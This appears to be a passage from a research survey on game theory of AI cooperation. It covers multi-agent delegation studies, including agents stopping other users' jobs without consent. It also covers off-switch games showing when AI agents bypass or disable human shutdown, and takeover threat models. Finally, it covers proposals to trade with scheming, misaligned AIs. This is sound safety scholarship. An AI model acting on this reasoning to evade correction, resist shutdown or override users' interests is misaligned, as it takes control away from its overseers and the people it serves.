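Perfectly obedient agents can still produce very poor outcomes. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma, exploiting the other side yields 1, being exploited yields 0, mutual cooperation yields 0.99 each, and mutual defection yields 0.01 each. Two perfectly capable agents, each perfectly aligned with its own principal, will both defect, and their principals will lose almost everything at stake. Sourbut and colleagues prove that games of this kind can make the loss arbitrarily close to total.

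A bad outcome doesn't always require a large conflict of interest. In the traveller's dilemma, described in the second section, collective alignment approaches 1 as the number of possible claims grows, yet the loss approaches the whole amount at stake. Small individual mistakes can also combine to produce a bad outcome. Sourbut and colleagues describe a game where flawless agents reach the best possible result, but agents that fall only slightly short of their best replies can end up close to the worst.

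Even perfect alignment and capability guarantee only an efficient outcome for the principals, not the highest possible total welfare. Suppose two assistants must agree on an early dinner, worth 6 to the first client and 2 to the second, or a late one, worth 3 and 4. The early dinner has the higher total, 8 against 7. Now suppose the second client's assistant counts all its payoffs double. Its preferences still match its client's exactly, but the assistants' totals are now 10 for the early dinner and 11 for the late one, so if they cooperate perfectly, they choose the late dinner. No alternative is better for both clients, but the clients' total is lower than it could have been, and the mathematics doesn't determine which weights would be fair.

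Sourbut and colleagues also simulated randomly generated games. They varied one of the four measures at a time, holding the other three at 0.9, and the principals' average payoff rose with each measure. In games with about ten outcomes, alignment mattered more than capability, which they attribute to coordination being easy in such small games.

Anyone using the measures in practice would have to estimate them from limited observations, and alignment proved far easier to estimate than capability. Watching agents only alone or only together doesn't reveal how well they would do in the other setting. Developers who test each model in isolation therefore can't learn its collective capability, however thorough they are.

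### One agent for everyone, or one each

In a delegation game, every principal has a separate agent, but people could also share one. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared the two arrangements in 77 scenarios where several users draw on the same limited resource. In one arrangement, a single agent, the coordinator, served everybody. In the other, each user had a separate agent, and only some teams of agents could exchange messages. The users' goals differed but left room for useful compromises. The researchers usually ran each scenario 20 times per arrangement, with up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba.

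The scenarios came from four settings. In the first, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight budget for running AI models, and the budget was too small for all their jobs. One group of four had 92 jobs that needed 288 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes, and a budget of 100 million. In the second, four programmers each wanted to add a correction to the same software before a deadline, but the testing machines could not handle all the corrections in time. In the third, patients needed urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, so an agent had to reschedule somebody else's routine appointment. In the fourth, groups shared a food order or a trip booking, and one user made a specific request, such as only a side dish.

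The table compares the coordinator with teams that could exchange messages, for the two Anthropic models. The budget and software figures are percentages of the best achievable value. The clinic figures are the percentage of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

| Setting | Claude Opus 5: coordinator | Claude Opus 5: team | Claude Sonnet 5: coordinator | Claude Sonnet 5: team |
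|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Software deadline | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84.3 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 65.3 |

For group orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured the user's request about twice as often as the teams. Teams that could not exchange messages rarely honoured it. For the computing budget, they achieved only 7 per cent of the best value with Opus 5 and 2 per cent with Sonnet 5.

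The gap arose partly because many agents did nothing. With the computing budget, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. For GPT-5.6-sol, an OpenAI model, it fell from 82 to 25 per cent. The OpenAI and Alibaba models also stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent, on average between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so a group can score well even when its agents treat individual users in ways those users would resent.

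Agents could exchange messages but didn't always use them well. In group orders and bookings, the agent that completed the transaction had been sent the request in at least 94 per cent of cases but had it in view in only 47 to 67 per cent, because agents could check out before reading their messages. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read all its messages. Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73 per cent of these reruns, compared with 46 per cent when the researchers reran the failed cases without the rule. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 62 and 30 per cent.

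In the clinic, Opus 5 teams did better without direct messages (81.0 per cent) than with them (69.5 per cent) in the runs available for comparison. Without messages, they could still pass on information through patient notes that all the agents could read. Opus 5 teams usually failed for reasons other than a lack of information. In 80 per cent of the cases where the facts about a patient arrived over several calls and the patient missed the deadline, some agent had all the facts by the end. The agents often booked a later day to avoid displacing anyone.

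Teams did much better when someone told them how to proceed. In the clinic, the researchers instructed agents to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from relatives and book before ending the call. The success rate rose to 95.3 per cent for Opus 5 and 91.8 per cent for Sonnet 5, higher than the coordinators had achieved without those instructions. With the computing budget, Paliskara and colleagues added a leader with no jobs of its own. Teams of every size did better with a leader, and a leader instructed to rank jobs by value helped groups of four and eight beat the coordinator.

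Going from one agent to many in this study both divides the work and gives each agent a different principal. Paliskara and colleagues didn't test a team of agents that all served the same principal, so we can't tell from their results how much of the gap comes from serving different principals. Unread messages and idle agents would also hurt a team with a single shared goal, and the success of simple instructions suggests that such failures account for much of the gap. The study is therefore good evidence that giving each user a separate agent can leave the group worse off, but weaker evidence that the users' conflicting interests are the cause.

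The scores also reflect what Dafoe and colleagues call the planner's perspective, a focus on the welfare of the whole group. A user whose job the coordinator drops might have preferred an agent that fought for it. Rivals may also not trust a common agent with their private information. Paliskara and colleagues acknowledge that shared workspaces can't always rely on a leader.

### Would a loyal agent cooperate anyway?

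A perfectly aligned agent should try to cooperate if its principal wants it to, so solving the vertical problem might seem to solve the horizontal one as well.

Part of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Hammond and colleagues use the word narrowly, for a system that acts on its principal's values and preferences, but note that some writers also require its conduct to be good. An assistant aligned in this broader sense might refuse to hoard restaurant tables because doing so would be unfair to strangers. A client who cared only about getting a table could then switch to an assistant that was willing to hoard them.

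The argument works in the narrow sense if clients value cooperation for its own sake, because their payoffs are then no longer those of a prisoner's dilemma. More often, people want cooperation for what it brings them. Each restaurant client prefers 3 to 1, but also prefers 5 to 3. A loyal assistant should therefore welcome a deal in which both sides hold back, but it serves its client badly if it holds back without good reason to expect the same from the other. Its loyalty doesn't enable it to make a promise that the other assistant can believe. Sourbut and colleagues observe that agents with better means of cooperating would not face a true prisoner's dilemma. But aligning each assistant with its client doesn't create such means, which include contracts, reputations and trusted intermediaries.

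Another version of the argument is that research on cooperation can wait, because aligned and very capable AI could later help people work out how to cooperate. This may be true of problems that leave time to ask for advice. Waiting is riskier for the early commitments described in the previous section, which could rule out better bargains before anyone has asked. If Critch and Krueger are right about how quickly powerful systems would multiply, many agents would also be dealing with one another before the advice was available.

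The results of Paliskara and colleagues partly support both sides. The researchers chose tasks that current models could handle for a single user, and teams of those models still did badly, so competence at serving one person was not enough. Yet a few sentences of instruction often closed the gap, which suggests that some of these problems are easy to fix once someone notices them. The researchers could give those instructions to every agent at once, but there may be nobody who can do that when agents belong to strangers or competitors.

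Hammond and colleagues accept that loyal agents can do less to improve the outcome when their principals are bitterly opposed. They suggest that these principals may still be able to avoid making the conflict worse by not deploying AI agents at all.

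## Is the machine an instrument or another party?

In a delegation game, an AI agent's payoffs can differ from its principal's, but the mathematics doesn't determine what the principal should do about this. If alignment succeeds, the two have a common interest and nothing to bargain over, but if it fails, they usually have mixed motives. For example, a developer's AI research assistant might do work that the developer values but also want some of the company's computing power for a project of its own. The two could in principle agree on a share, or the developer could treat the wish as a fault and retrain the assistant until it no longer has it.

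Researchers disagree about which response is safer. Some hope to avoid the choice by building machines that share a person's goal but are unsure what it is. Others want people to have the final say whatever the machine's goals are. A more recent proposal is to treat a misaligned system as another party and trade with it.

### A shared goal that only the person knows

In an assistance game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three co-authors introduced in 2016, a person and a machine receive the same payoff, but only the person knows what it depends on. The machine has to learn this from the person's actions. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applied the idea to the worry that a capable machine would stop people from switching it off. A machine could do this even without a survival instinct, because almost any goal is harder to achieve once the power is off.

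The machine moves first, and it can carry out its plan without permission, tell the person about the plan and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Suppose an AI assistant is deciding whether to book a non-refundable holiday for a client. It estimates a 70 per cent chance that she would love the trip, which would be worth 40, and a 30 per cent chance that she would hate it, which would be worth −60.

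| Assistant's choice | If she would love the trip | If she would hate it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book at once | 40 | −60 | 10 |
| Ask and wait | 40 | 0 | 28 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Asking is worth 18 more than booking at once because the client's veto prevents an average loss of 18 (0.3 × 60). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always chooses correctly, asking is never worse than the other two options, and is better whenever the machine assigns some probability to both a good and a bad outcome.

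The result depends on the shared goal. A booking program that gained 10 from every sale, whatever the client thought of the trip, would average only 7 by asking, so it would book at once. The client's decision must also carry information. If a random power cut stopped the assistant half the time, waiting would be worth 5, less than the 10 from booking at once.

The person must also be fairly competent. If the client makes the wrong choice with probability e, asking is worth 28 − 46e, so the assistant should book without asking once e is above about 39 per cent. If the assistant were 95 per cent sure that she would love the trip, the limit would fall to about 7 per cent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which shouldn't offer an off switch to a toddler it is taking to preschool alone. Wängberg and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The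 Off-Switch Game*, give the example of share trading in milliseconds, where a person can't process the data in time.

Designers can't solve this by making the machine as unsure as possible. It would ask more often, but it would also be worse at choosing what to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that if the machine has another way to get the information, it might disable the switch, use that instead and decide for itself.

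Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025) found in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that a machine that knows things a person doesn't will sometimes avoid being shut down, even when both play optimally. For instance, an assistant might discover that its client's hotel is about to close, but have no time to explain this before the last room elsewhere is taken. The client would veto a change of hotel that she would have approved if she had known.

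### Several machines with one overseer

A machine that would wait for permission when alone may not wait when other machines are involved. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows this with two AI agents that each control an advertising campaign and answer to the same marketing manager. Each agent can launch its campaign without permission, ask the manager first, or scrap the campaign.

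The manager makes mistakes, but fewer when more is at stake. She approves a plan worth U with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a higher β means more mistakes. If a lone agent's estimate of U follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Agrawal and colleagues prove that it prefers to ask exactly when

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β).

In the example, σ and β both equal 1, so the limit is 0.5. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48. If both campaigns run, they split the budget, and the result is 0.4 times the value of the first plus 0.6 times the value of the second. The table lists what each agent expects, with agent 1 first.

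| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 asks | Agent 2 scraps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 asks | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 scraps | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Each agent prefers to ask the manager for permission if the other scraps its campaign. Each also expects a better result if both ask than if both launch without permission. But both launching is the only equilibrium in which neither agent randomises. An agent that asks lets the manager choose to run only the other agent's campaign, which the asking agent expects to lose money, and it can prevent this by launching its own.

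The agents and the manager all receive the same real payoff. The agents differ only in what they expect, but that is enough to make them bypass the manager. Making each machine willing to accept correction therefore doesn't guarantee that the group will accept it.

The problem disappears if the values of the two campaigns add up, because one agent's choice then doesn't affect how much the other gains by asking. But a small bonus for running both can bring it back. If an agent expects its own action to be worth 0.4 and the bonus is 0.15, the action adds 0.55 when the other agent acts, which is above the limit of 0.5, so the agent stops asking. Agrawal and colleagues report similar failures for several other ways of combining the values. Their agents choose simultaneously and can't communicate, so letting them communicate might help.

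In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues imagined two countries whose AI systems detect the same threat to undersea cables. If both systems wait for permission, each country gets a payoff of 6, and if both act at once, each gets 3. If only one acts, its country gets 4 and the other gets 2. Both waiting and both acting are equilibria. With these payoffs, a system should wait only if it thinks there is more than a one-third chance that the other will wait. Because there are two overseers instead of one, neither overseer can order both systems to wait.

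### Giving the person the last word

The assistant in the off-switch game accepts a veto because it expects the veto to be useful. On another view, a person's authority over a machine should not depend on the machine's estimate of her judgement. A client, for example, is entitled to turn down a holiday she would have enjoyed. Developers also can't easily distinguish a machine that has better judgement than the person from one that is wrongly confident. If the machine's goals turn out to be wrong, the remedy is to correct them, since partly satisfying them would leave the fault in place.

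This protection can lower the average payoff. Suppose the assistant is 95 per cent sure about the holiday and the client makes the wrong choice 10 per cent of the time. Booking at once is worth 35 on average and asking is worth 33.9, so obedience lowers the average by 1.1. But if the assistant is overconfident and the true chance that it is right is 70 per cent, booking at once is worth 10 and asking is worth 23.4.

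AI researchers call a machine "corrigible" if it lets people correct it or shut it down. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues tried to make a machine corrigible by adjusting its payoffs. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best Soares's group could achieve was a machine indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) sets stricter conditions. The machine must never disable, hide or press the switch, and must never do anything that increases the expected loss of human control compared with doing nothing. Any agents it creates must meet the same conditions.

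Rewards can also teach a machine to defer. In Overman and Bayati's *The Oversight Game* (2025), an AI system chooses at each step whether to act alone or ask. It learns to ask because of how the rewards are set up, without any built-in doubt about what the person wants. However, it defers only as long as the rewards make asking worthwhile.

### Trade as an alternative to struggle

Current law treats AI systems as property, so an owner can modify or delete them at will. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that this legal treatment will become dangerous once misaligned systems are capable enough to resist. Their model has two players, humans and AIs, each able to attack or ignore the other. A human attack includes shutting an AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. An AI attack is any attempt to permanently take power away from humans.

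| | Attack | Ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| Ignore | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack. Threatening to punish the AI wouldn't deter it, because it already expects humans to shut it down.

Salib and Goldstein first consider a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed, which resembles laws against cruelty to animals. Humans could still make the AI work for them. In their example, an obedient AI gets 1,500 and humans get 3,500. Neither side has reason to change course, since the AI would get only 1,000 by attacking and humans would get only 3,000 by leaving it alone. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have only 3,999 to divide, which is too little to give the AI more than 1,000 and keep more than 3,000. The AI also has reason to doubt that the right will last, since everything it gains comes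 at humans' expense.

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, all of which companies already have. An AI could then agree to develop a vaccine in return for computing time. A contract never to attack would be worthless, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce small exchanges, and both sides gain from each one. If every trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth 5,001 to each side, slightly more than the attacker would gain from a successful attack.

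The result is a stag hunt. Peaceful trade is an equilibrium, but so is mutual attack. If peaceful trade is worth V to each side and p is the probability that the other side trades, trading is the better choice when

p > 1000/(V − 4000).

Each side must be 99.9 per cent sure that the other will cooperate when V is 5,001, but only about 17 per cent sure when V is 10,000. Salib and Goldstein argue that granting the rights would itself signal that humans intend to trade.

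Their model treats later gains as worth as much as immediate ones. They say that discounting later gains would generally just mean more trades were needed, but if there is more than a 0.06 per cent chance after each trade that the relationship will end, even an unlimited series of trades is worth less than 5,000 on average. Larger gains per trade would raise the 0.06 per cent threshold. The model also keeps the prize for attacking at 5,000 however rich the two sides become, although a real attacker might seize the new wealth as well.

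Someone who favours authority would object to the model's assumptions that retraining a faulty system is an attack and that each side can do the other serious damage. If developers can still correct the system easily, there is no prisoner's dilemma. Salib and Goldstein accept this for today's systems, which they consider weak enough for people to control. They also acknowledge that the conflict could instead resemble chicken or a stag hunt, and say they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to solve.

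### Deals and the promises they need

Developers could also make deals without waiting for new laws. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, from June 2025, considers AI systems that secretly work against their developers but have less than a 1 per cent chance of gaining lasting control. Such a system will soon be obsolete, and a more powerful successor may not share its goals. It might therefore accept payment for revealing its misalignment, reporting security holes or no longer sabotaging safety research. The developer would donate money to a foundation, whose trustees would spend it on the system's behalf, as long as the spending did no harm.

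The system would have good reason to doubt the offer. It can't sue, and it may forget the negotiation while the company remembers everything the system admitted. *Being honest with AIs* adds that people control much of what AI systems remember and perceive, so a system may not be able to tell a real offer from a test. Redwood Research suggests paying at once when a system shows immediate improvement, and letting it deal with a foundation so that it doesn't have to trust the company.

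The machine's promises are also hard to rely on. A developer can check a reported security hole straight away, but may not be able to tell whether sabotage has stopped. An agreement made in one conversation must hold in all the machine's other conversations. Redwood Research proposes training the machine on documents about the deal and holding back most of the payment until better tools can show whether it kept the agreement.

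Doubts on both sides can rule out a deal that would otherwise be worthwhile. Suppose the system's cooperation is worth 100 to a developer, and the system would accept a guaranteed payment of 20. If the system thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of being paid, the developer must offer 40. If the developer must pay whether or not the system cooperates, and thinks cooperation is 50 per cent likely, it expects to receive 50 in value for that 40, a gain of 10. If both probabilities fall to 40 per cent, the developer must offer 50 for an expected value of 40.

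*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* treats the credibility of human promises as a smaller obstacle than earlier work did, and other obstacles as larger. A technology company has no authority to promise a share of humanity's future resources, and the gains from a deal may be small. The paper therefore suggests favouring deals that both sides can complete and check quickly.

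The other two views avoid this problem because neither relies on promises. A machine that shares a person's goal has no reason to demand anything in return for accepting a veto, and a corrigible machine accepts correction even if no one has promised it anything. But developers must be able to verify that they have built such a machine, and a misaligned system could claim to be one.

### Whether the machine's welfare counts

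If cooperation means improving joint welfare, we have to decide whether that includes the machine's welfare. In the off-switch game, the machine's payoff is the person's payoff, so adding the two would count the same benefit twice. The model leaves out any separate interest the machine might have in staying on. The authority view also gives the machine's wishes no independent weight, though an owner might still have moral reasons to treat the machine well.

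In the trade model, the AI's payoffs count because they help predict what it will do. Salib and Goldstein's argument does not depend on whether the AI is conscious. They set that question aside because philosophers and scientists disagree about which beings can suffer and how to tell. They also doubt that people would grant AIs rights out of kindness if doing so required sacrifices, given how people treat farm animals. They still expect contract and property rights to serve an AI's welfare, if it has any, because an AI may know better than people what is good for it.

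But rights based on danger and rights based on welfare can protect different machines. This safety argument gives little reason to protect a weak system that could suffer, because the system poses no threat, but it would support rights for a powerful system that felt nothing. Whether an AI's welfare counts also affects which outcome is best. In Salib and Goldstein's example, humans get 3,500 of a total of 5,000 when they exploit an obedient AI, and 3,000 of a total of 6,000 when each side leaves the other alone. Exploitation is therefore better if only human welfare counts, and worse if the AI's payoff represents welfare that counts equally.

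Moral concern for an AI can also weaken the case for making a deal with it. *A taxonomy of barriers* suggests that if a system's wishes take very few resources to satisfy, it may be wrong to satisfy them only in return for help. A developer that satisfied them unconditionally would have less to offer in a deal.

### What changes as machines become more powerful

A machine in an assistance game has less reason to ask as it becomes more certain what the person wants. This is harmless if the machine is right, but a machine that is confidently wrong may bypass the person when she most needs to intervene. The authority view avoids this problem by requiring the machine to defer however confident it is. But once a machine is strong enough to resist, people can no longer force it to defer, so its own goals must make it accept correction.

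Trade can remain worthwhile even if AI becomes better than people at everything. Salib and Goldstein compare this to a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She still saves $200 by paying an accountant $300 to do it, because the half-hour would cost her $500 in lost fees. Similarly, an AI with limited computing power might pay people to do less valuable work. This trade would stop if people's work had no value to the AI, or if keeping people alive used energy that the AI had better uses for. An AI that could also defeat humanity while losing almost nothing would have no reason to keep trading.

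Rights could help an AI reach that point by letting it buy computing power, weapons or influence. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights, such as a ban on an AI improving its own abilities without human oversight. They also suggest that people keep a deterrent against attack, such as a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips. They would grant the rights by the time the first system that could seriously threaten people arrives, and would rather act too early than too late. They recognise that rights might be hard to withdraw, but expect people to override those rights if AIs attempted a takeover.

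The deals that Redwood Research describes also depend on timing, because they require a system that can do useful work or cause harm but has little chance of taking over. *A taxonomy of barriers* warns that if progress is fast, the period when such systems exist could be very short. A single jump in ability could turn a system that developers control almost perfectly into one that wants more than they can credibly offer.

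## People and machines as partners

The payoffs in the restaurant game are the same whether the players are two people, two machines, or one of each. But a payoff table leaves out what each player expects of the other, whether they would feel guilty about exploiting the other, and how much of the other's reasoning they can check. These things depend on the kind of partner and can change the outcome.

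### Why agents trained with copies struggle with people

Self-play, in which an agent improves by playing against copies of itself, has produced programs that beat human experts at Go. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, asked whether it also produces good teammates. In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent can safely plan for the opponent's best move, because the opponent's mistakes only help it. In one of their examples, the agent picks a move that should earn 3 and gets 7 when the opponent blunders. When both players share one payoff, expecting perfect play is dangerous. In an example of this, the agent picks a move that would earn 8 with a perfect partner but gets 1 when the partner slips.

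Agents that train together can also settle on conventions that nobody else knows. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, some agents used the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, a meaning that no human partner would have guessed.

Carroll and colleagues tested this with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait, and serve the soup. Every delivery earns both of them 20 points, so their interests are identical. Some agents learned through self-play, and others trained with a population of AI partners. A third kind trained with a model that had learned to imitate people from about 16 recorded games per kitchen. Sixty people then each played in five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agents trained with the imitation of people did better than the other two kinds in three kitchens and about as well as the better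 of them in the other two.

In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agents used only one, and waited beside it while the person filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they would go round in only one direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. The performance gap between the kinds of agent was smaller with real people than in simulation, perhaps because people worked out what the self-play agents were trying to do and adapted.

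Carroll and colleagues suggested that self-play might work better if one agent trained in many different kitchens, since it would need more general habits. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier team found that training in varied kitchens was enough to make self-play agents better partners for people. But it didn't fully replace training with varied partners. In a simple task where two agents had to meet at one of two goals, self-play agents trained in varied locations coped with new ones as long as the partner was familiar. When the partner was also new, they scored about half as much as an agent that had trained with varied partners.

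Zhang and colleagues got both kinds of variety by training several agents by self-play in many computer-generated kitchens and keeping early, middle and late versions of each, so that their skill would differ. A new agent then trained with the whole group. It also had to predict what the kitchen would look like a moment later, which is hard to do without anticipating the partner. In a test with 73 people in two kitchens that were new to it, this agent scored higher than five other agents, four of which had trained in those kitchens. The participants rated it more adaptable and less frustrating than the others.

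This is progress since 2019, but the new kitchens still involve the same game and the same goal. Zhang and colleagues say that a household robot able to help many different people in many different homes remains out of reach. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), a study with 40 players, found that pairs of a person and an AI still generally scored lower than pairs of AIs, and attributed this to differences in how well people knew the game. Speed is another obstacle. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) slowed its agents to a human pace before pairing them with people.

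Language models don't need to learn from scratch how people behave, but coordination can be hard for them too. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) found in *Playing repeated games with large language models* that the models they tested did well in the repeated prisoner's dilemma but poorly in games like Bach or Stravinsky, where the players want to go to a concert together but prefer different ones. GPT-4 coordinated better when prompted to think about the other player before choosing.

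### How people treat partners they know to be machines

An agent that plays well may still get less cooperation from people because it is a machine. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with either another person or a bot. The bot rewarded cooperation, forgave occasional lapses and punished long runs of defection. The researchers told about half of the players the truth about whether their partner was a person or a bot, and told the rest the opposite. This design separates the effect of how the partner played from the effect of what people believed it was.

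The bots obtained slightly more cooperation than the human partners did, 46 per cent compared with 41. But players who believed they faced a bot cooperated about ten percentage points less, whether or not they were right. The difference wasn't significant in the first round, but it was in the second and third, after allowing for what the partner had done so far. The researchers also told another 190 players, truthfully, that their partners were bots, and added that people do better if they treat the bot as a human. This advice made no difference. Over time the bots lowered their estimates of the payoffs from playing with people, which made them less likely to try for mutual cooperation, so the players' prejudice was partly self-fulfilling.

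People might cooperate less with machines than with other people because they don't trust a machine to cooperate, or because they don't mind exploiting one that does. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) separated the two explanations by asking players for their predictions as well as their choices in games played only once. In the trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or hand the decision to the second player, who chooses between 70 points each and taking 100 while the first player gets nothing. When the first player trusted them, 75 per cent of second players chose the equal split with a person, but only 34 per cent did with an AI. Yet second players had been about equally likely to expect trust from a person (79 per cent) and from an AI (83 per cent).

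In the stag hunt, defecting against a cooperator puts a player ahead of the partner but lowers the player's own score. Players cooperated with an AI about as often as with a person in this game, so they weren't mainly trying to beat the machine. In another game, the partner could take a risk that could only benefit the player. Among players who then had the chance to return the favour, 43 per cent did so with a person and 22 per cent with an AI. Those who exploited an AI also felt less guilty than those who exploited a person.

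They may have had no reason to feel guilty, since a program has no use for points. In later versions, Karpus and colleagues told some players that the AI earned money for an institution, and players still exploited it in the trust game. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment with 3,552 people in which ChatGPT made choices on behalf of another participant, who received the resulting payoff. The table gives the percentage of people in each study who made the cooperative choice or, for the coordination game, the most common choice.

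| Decision | Karpus and colleagues: person | AI | Dvorak and colleagues: person | ChatGPT acting for a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting the other player | 74 | 78 | 74 | 62 |
| Repaying trust | 75 | 34 | – | – |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49 | 36 | 56 | 49 |
| Chicken | 69 | 56 | – | – |
| Stag hunt | 86 | 80 | 76 | 70 |
| Coordination | – | – | 69 | 60 |

So people cooperated less with the AI even when a real person stood to lose. Mistrust seems to have mattered more in this study. Participants rated the AI as less trustworthy and less cooperative than people, and fewer of them took the risk of trusting it. The drop in cooperation disappeared when players didn't know whether a person or ChatGPT was choosing, even though they expected others to delegate and players delegated about 41 per cent of choices in that condition to ChatGPT. Someone who openly sends an AI to negotiate may therefore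 get a worse deal than someone who does so secretly, however well the AI negotiates.

This behaviour isn't universal. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared them with 604 earlier players in the United States. The Japanese players cooperated with AI agents as much as with people, and felt much the same about exploiting either.

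### Partners that can talk

Most of the machines in these experiments couldn't talk with the other player. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026), 1,152 Chinese students each played ten prisoner's dilemmas, every time with a new partner they could exchange messages with beforehand. The machine partners were copies of GPT-4 instructed to be selfish, cooperative or fair, where "fair" meant balancing both sides' interests while slightly favouring its own. When students knew they faced a machine, only the fair agents got as much cooperation as human partners did. Students exploited the cooperative agents, which always kept their promises.

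The fair agents sometimes broke a promise to cooperate, and people cooperated most with agents that did so occasionally. Wang and colleagues warn that this is only a correlation. The agents also differed in other ways, including how they argued, so breaking promises may not have helped.

In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) studied longer relationships. They had 234 people play seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with an 80 per cent chance of another round each time. Players earned 30 each if both cooperated and 17 each if both defected, while a lone defector earned 37 and the other player nothing. By the same reasoning as for the repeated restaurant game, cooperating can be worthwhile once the chance of another round reaches 35 per cent. The actual chance was well above that, so players could sustain cooperation if they expected it of each other.

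People cooperated with GPT-5.2 in 49 per cent of rounds when there was no chat. One chat before the first round raised this to 84 per cent, and a chat before every round raised it only to 85. People who chatted before every round with another person cooperated about 8 percentage points less than those who chatted with the AI, though the gap was no longer statistically significant by the last three games. The AI nearly always opened by cooperating and rarely defected first, so there were few breakdowns in cooperation for later chats to repair.

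People's most common strategy also seems to have been tit-for-tat (copying the partner's last move) with a human partner, but unconditional cooperation with the AI. Few games contained any defection, so it is hard to tell these strategies apart from the data.

The two experiments differ in whether a partner could punish a broken promise. Wang and colleagues' students never met the same partner twice, so they could exploit an agent that always cooperated without facing retaliation. Anwar and Georgalos's AI could retaliate, and did so for longer than people usually do. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review, likewise reports that rewards and punishments can reduce the bias against machines. But Anwar and Georgalos didn't include pairs of people who couldn't chat, so their experiment doesn't show whether talking removed a penalty against machines or repeated play had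 already removed it.

### Programs that read each other

Two machines can cooperate in ways that a person can't. Suppose each restaurant client leaves the booking to a program that can read the other client's program before it acts. Both clients choose a program that reserves one table if the other program's code is identical to its own, and several tables otherwise.

When the two programs meet, each finds a match and reserves one table, so both clients get 3. If one client switched to any other program, hoping for 5, the programs would no longer match. The unchanged program would then reserve several tables, and the client who switched would get 1 at best. The two original programs therefore form a program equilibrium, which *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) defines as a set of programs that no player can profitably change alone. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz named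 the idea in 2004. According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), McAfee and Howard had used the same technique in the 1980s.

Repetition can also sustain cooperation, but only when the players are likely enough to meet again. The matching programs cooperate in a single meeting, even without goodwill on either side, because each client's code serves as a verifiable promise to cooperate if and only if the other client does.

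Defection remains possible. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) points out that any equilibrium of the original game is also an equilibrium of the new one, because players can submit programs that ignore each other's code. If one client's program always reserves several tables, the other client can do no better than to submit one that does the same.

The matching rule is also brittle. If one programmer adds a comment or renames a variable, the two programs no longer match, and both reserve several tables. Researchers have designed more robust programs. One cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its choice. Two such programs always cooperate, because each simulation starts another until one cooperates outright, and that choice is then copied back up the chain. A program that always defects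 gains little against this design. It averages 5ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε, which is 1.2 if ε is 5 per cent and well below the 3 from mutual cooperation. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* shows that this program also cooperates with one of a different design, which cooperates if it can prove that the other will. Two developers can therefore cooperate without agreeing on the same code.

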